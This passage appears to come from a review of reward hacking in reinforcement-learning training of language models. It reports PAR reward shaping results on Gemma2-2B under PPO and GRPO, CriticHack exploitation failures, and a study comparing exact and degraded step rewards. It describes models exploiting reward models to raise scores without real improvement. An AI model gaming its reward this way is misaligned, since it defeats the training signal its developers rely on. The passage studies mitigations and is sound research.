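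Fu and colleagues tested PAR on Gemma2-2B. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the replies against those of the starting model. After one epoch of training, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 0.4 per cent with raw scores and 75.4 per cent with PAR. Rescaling the scores between the lowest and highest seen so far gave 70.9 per cent, and merging five reward models into one gave 63.2 per cent. Only PAR still performed well after a second epoch.

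Limiting scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0.0 per cent. The limit rises with the average, so it doesn't stop the reward from growing, which may explain the failure. PAR's upper limit is fixed at 1.

These results come from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another common training algorithm. When Fu and colleagues used GRPO, they saw no exploitation even without PAR. The win rate fell late in training, but so did the learned reward. They attribute the lack of exploitation to GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group. GRPO doesn't always protect against exploitation, though, because it greatly increased wrong-drawer failures in one of the *CriticHack* experiments.

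### Training with exact step rewards

A PRM's scores are estimates, so when training fails it is hard to separate the effect of scoring errors from the effect of rewarding steps at all. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) addresses this with tasks in which a program can check both a model's decision and the reasons it gives. The experiments compare exact rewards from this program with seven degraded versions, each with a fault at one stage. One version checks only outcomes, another applies an out-of-date set of rules, and a third uses a language model as judge.

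Rewards for the outcome alone stopped being informative within a few training steps, which supports the case for rewarding the reasoning too. But training with the exact rewards produced no significant gain on other tasks, so removing the errors from step rewards doesn't guarantee a better model. The study neither confirms nor contradicts the corrections Clip, Delta, the minimum and GRM, because it varies the accuracy of the checker rather than how scores enter the reward.
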